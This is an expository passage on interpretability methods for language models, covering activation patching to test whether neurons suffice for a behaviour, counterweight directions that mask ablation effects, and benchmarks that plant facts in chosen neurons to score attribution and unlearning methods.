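Ablation can show that a model needs a set of neurons for a behaviour, but not that those neurons are enough to produce it. Hanna and colleagues test whether a circuit is enough by ablating everything outside it. For a small set of neurons, a more informative test is to patch their activations from one prompt into another that differs in both task and fact, and see what carries over.

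Suppose the source prompt is "The capital of France is". The target prompt contains a passage that falsely gives Osaka as the capital of Japan and Lyon as the capital of France. The prompt then asks for Japan's capital according to the passage, and the model normally answers "Osaka". After the patch, each possible answer suggests a different role for the patched neurons.

| Answer | What the patch carried over |
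|---|---|
| Osaka | Neither the task nor the fact |
| Tokyo | Recall, without the fact |
| Lyon | The entity France, without recall |
| Paris | Both, or only the word "Paris" |

A second source prompt can resolve the ambiguity in the last row. Its passage correctly names Paris as the capital of France, and the prompt asks the model to copy the capital. If the set carries the word "Paris", patching from this prompt should still produce "Paris". If the set carries the task and the entity, the patch should keep the model copying and change the country to France, so the model should answer "Lyon".

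A patch may have an effect without changing the model's answer. If the model favours "Osaka" over "Tokyo" by 5 logits and the patch reduces this lead by 2, the top answer does not change. The researcher should therefore measure the logits of all four answers. For comparison, the researcher can patch every MLP neuron at the same positions. If that reduces the lead by 4, the selected neurons account for half of the effect that MLP neurons can have in this test.

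Merullo and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on whole MLP layers. They inserted a capital-city vector into unrelated text, and the results suggested that the vector carried the relation without the individual fact. Repeating the experiment with a set of task-specific neurons and a set of factual neurons would show whether single neurons carry the relation and the fact separately.

Tests of sufficiency also need controls. Patching the matched neurons from the same source shows whether any set of that size would have the same effect. A patch can create a combination of activations that never occurs normally, so the set being tested should also pass the ablation test.

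### When ablation appears to do nothing

A model may keep a fact after losing neurons that normally contribute to it. This can happen with the degenerate knowledge neurons that Chen and colleagues describe, where either of two sets can support the fact. Later layers can also offset the damage, which researchers call self-repair and often describe as other components compensating for the ablated ones.

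Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation. They studied true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found one or two core neurons in each that carried much of the verdict. They then looked at directions, mostly in later layers, whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth. These directions included MLP neurons and parts of attention heads. For each direction $r$, they measured its contribution $E_r$ to the right verdict while they varied the dose $\lambda$ applied to the core neurons:

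$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The first term is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core neurons, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the contribution changes with them. Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of the 68, so those directions opposed the core neurons' signal. Ahmad and colleagues call those 52 directions counterweights.

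A counterweight is already active in the normal model, so no component has to switch on after the ablation. For example, suppose a core neuron adds 3 to the margin for the right answer, a counterweight subtracts 2, and the rest of the model adds 4. The margin is 5. Removing the core neuron's signal also removes the counterweight's effect, so the margin falls only to 4. The drop of 1 correctly measures what the model loses, but it understates the neuron's own contribution of 3.

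Halving the core neuron's signal can help distinguish the counterweight from a backup that switches on. With the counterweight, the margin at half strength is 4 + 1.5 − 1 = 4.5, midway between 5 with the full signal and 4 with none. Now suppose instead that the rest of the model adds only 2, and a backup adds another 2 only once the signal is gone. The margins with the full signal and with none are still 5 and 4, but the margin at half strength is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

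Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the results at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the new results, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these directions, although, as they acknowledge, other smooth curves might fit as well. They chose the directions by the words they promote or suppress and tested one type of question at one token, so the paper does not rule out components elsewhere that switch on after an ablation.

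A researcher who finds no effect can repeat the ablation while holding later neurons at their normal activations, which measures the ablated neuron's contribution before later layers offset it. In the example with the counterweight, the margin would fall by the full 3. This check matters for the double dissociation because later layers may offset damage to one task more than to another. Ablating a set of neurons could then seem to spare naming even though the set contributes as much to naming as to checking.

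### Planting the answer in advance

All these tests evaluate a list of neurons by the neurons' effects, because nobody knows which neurons a pretrained model uses. Comparing the list with one from another attribution method would only show whether the two methods agree. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing in advance which neurons would hold a piece of information.

They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they made a fresh copy of the model, chose 0.1% or 1% of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested how many of the chosen neurons each of five methods could find.

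The most successful method, Hard Concrete, learns a multiplier for every neuron and pushes as many multipliers as possible towards zero while the model still has to reproduce the sentence. When information was planted in 0.1% of neurons, the top 0.5% of the method's ranking contained over 80% of those neurons in three of the four models. A random list of that length would contain 0.5% of them on average. But the list is five times as long as the true set, so even when it includes 80% of the planted neurons, 84% of its entries are other neurons. Ranking by activation did worst of the five methods, though still much better than chance. Chang and colleagues did not test the difference of means.

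They also tested the methods on text that the models had memorized in pretraining, for which the right neurons are unknown. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after they zeroed 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B.

| Method | Target text | Other memorized texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming, a similar method | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
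| Activations | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Integrated gradients look more selective than Hard Concrete here partly because they did less damage overall. Zeroing only 0.1% of neurons with Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other texts. This effect on the target is similar to that of integrated gradients, and the selectivity is slightly better. Comparisons of selectivity should therefore use sets of neurons that do similar damage to the target.

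In GPT2-XL, ablating the neurons identified for one mailing address also impaired the model's recall of other addresses. Chang and colleagues suggest that the method may have failed to find neurons specific to one text, or that the model may share neurons between related texts. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by planting information in a model, but Chang and colleagues planted only one sentence per model.

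In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted much more information. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's personal details, dividing 1,200 people into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. Training on ordinary text in the same run could change all the weights, which helped preserve the models' general abilities.

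They used these models to test unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. For each method, they measured how well its weight changes identified the planted weights. The score is an AUC, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, while a method given the location of the planted weights scored 0.915. The existing method still suppressed the information almost as well.

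A method can have an AUC near 0.5 even if it changed only planted weights. If it changed one in a hundred of them and no other weights, it would score 0.505, because the AUC counts ties as half. This probably does not explain the score of 0.515, since the method with that score can change weights throughout the model. That method did suppress the information, which shows that an intervention can remove a behaviour without targeting the place where training stored it.

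Neither benchmark plants a task, and the groups in *LACUNA* never share weights. Testing whether a method can separate tasks from facts under superposition would require a planted task and groups that share weights. A researcher could invent 200 people with birthplaces, and a new operation such as answering with a made-up code for a city. They would choose 1,000 neurons for the facts and 1,000 for the operation, with 250 in both sets. Training on the facts would use several kinds of question and change only the first set. Training on the operation would use other people and change only the second set. Alternating the two kinds of training would keep one from overwriting the other.

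The training should change the neurons' input weights as well as their output vectors. Chang and colleagues changed only the output vectors, so training could not directly alter which inputs the planted neurons responded to. A search based on differences in activation would find little in such a model.

Suppose a search for the operation then returns 1,000 neurons, of which 700 belong to the planted task set, 250 belong only to the factual set, and 50 belong to neither. The search has found 70% of the task neurons, but also a third of the 750 neurons planted only for facts. Repeating it with better-matched prompts, or with attribution instead of the difference of means, would show how much each change reduces this error. Varying the overlap between the two sets from none to complete would show how much overlap each method can tolerate.

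Before scoring any method, the researcher should run the double dissociation on the planted sets. The new operation may also need neurons that are on neither list because they already handled codes or city names. Sharing neurons does not guarantee superposition, because the 250 shared neurons might learn to respond only when the operation and a planted fact occur together. The researcher can check for this by measuring their activations on all four combinations of task and fact.
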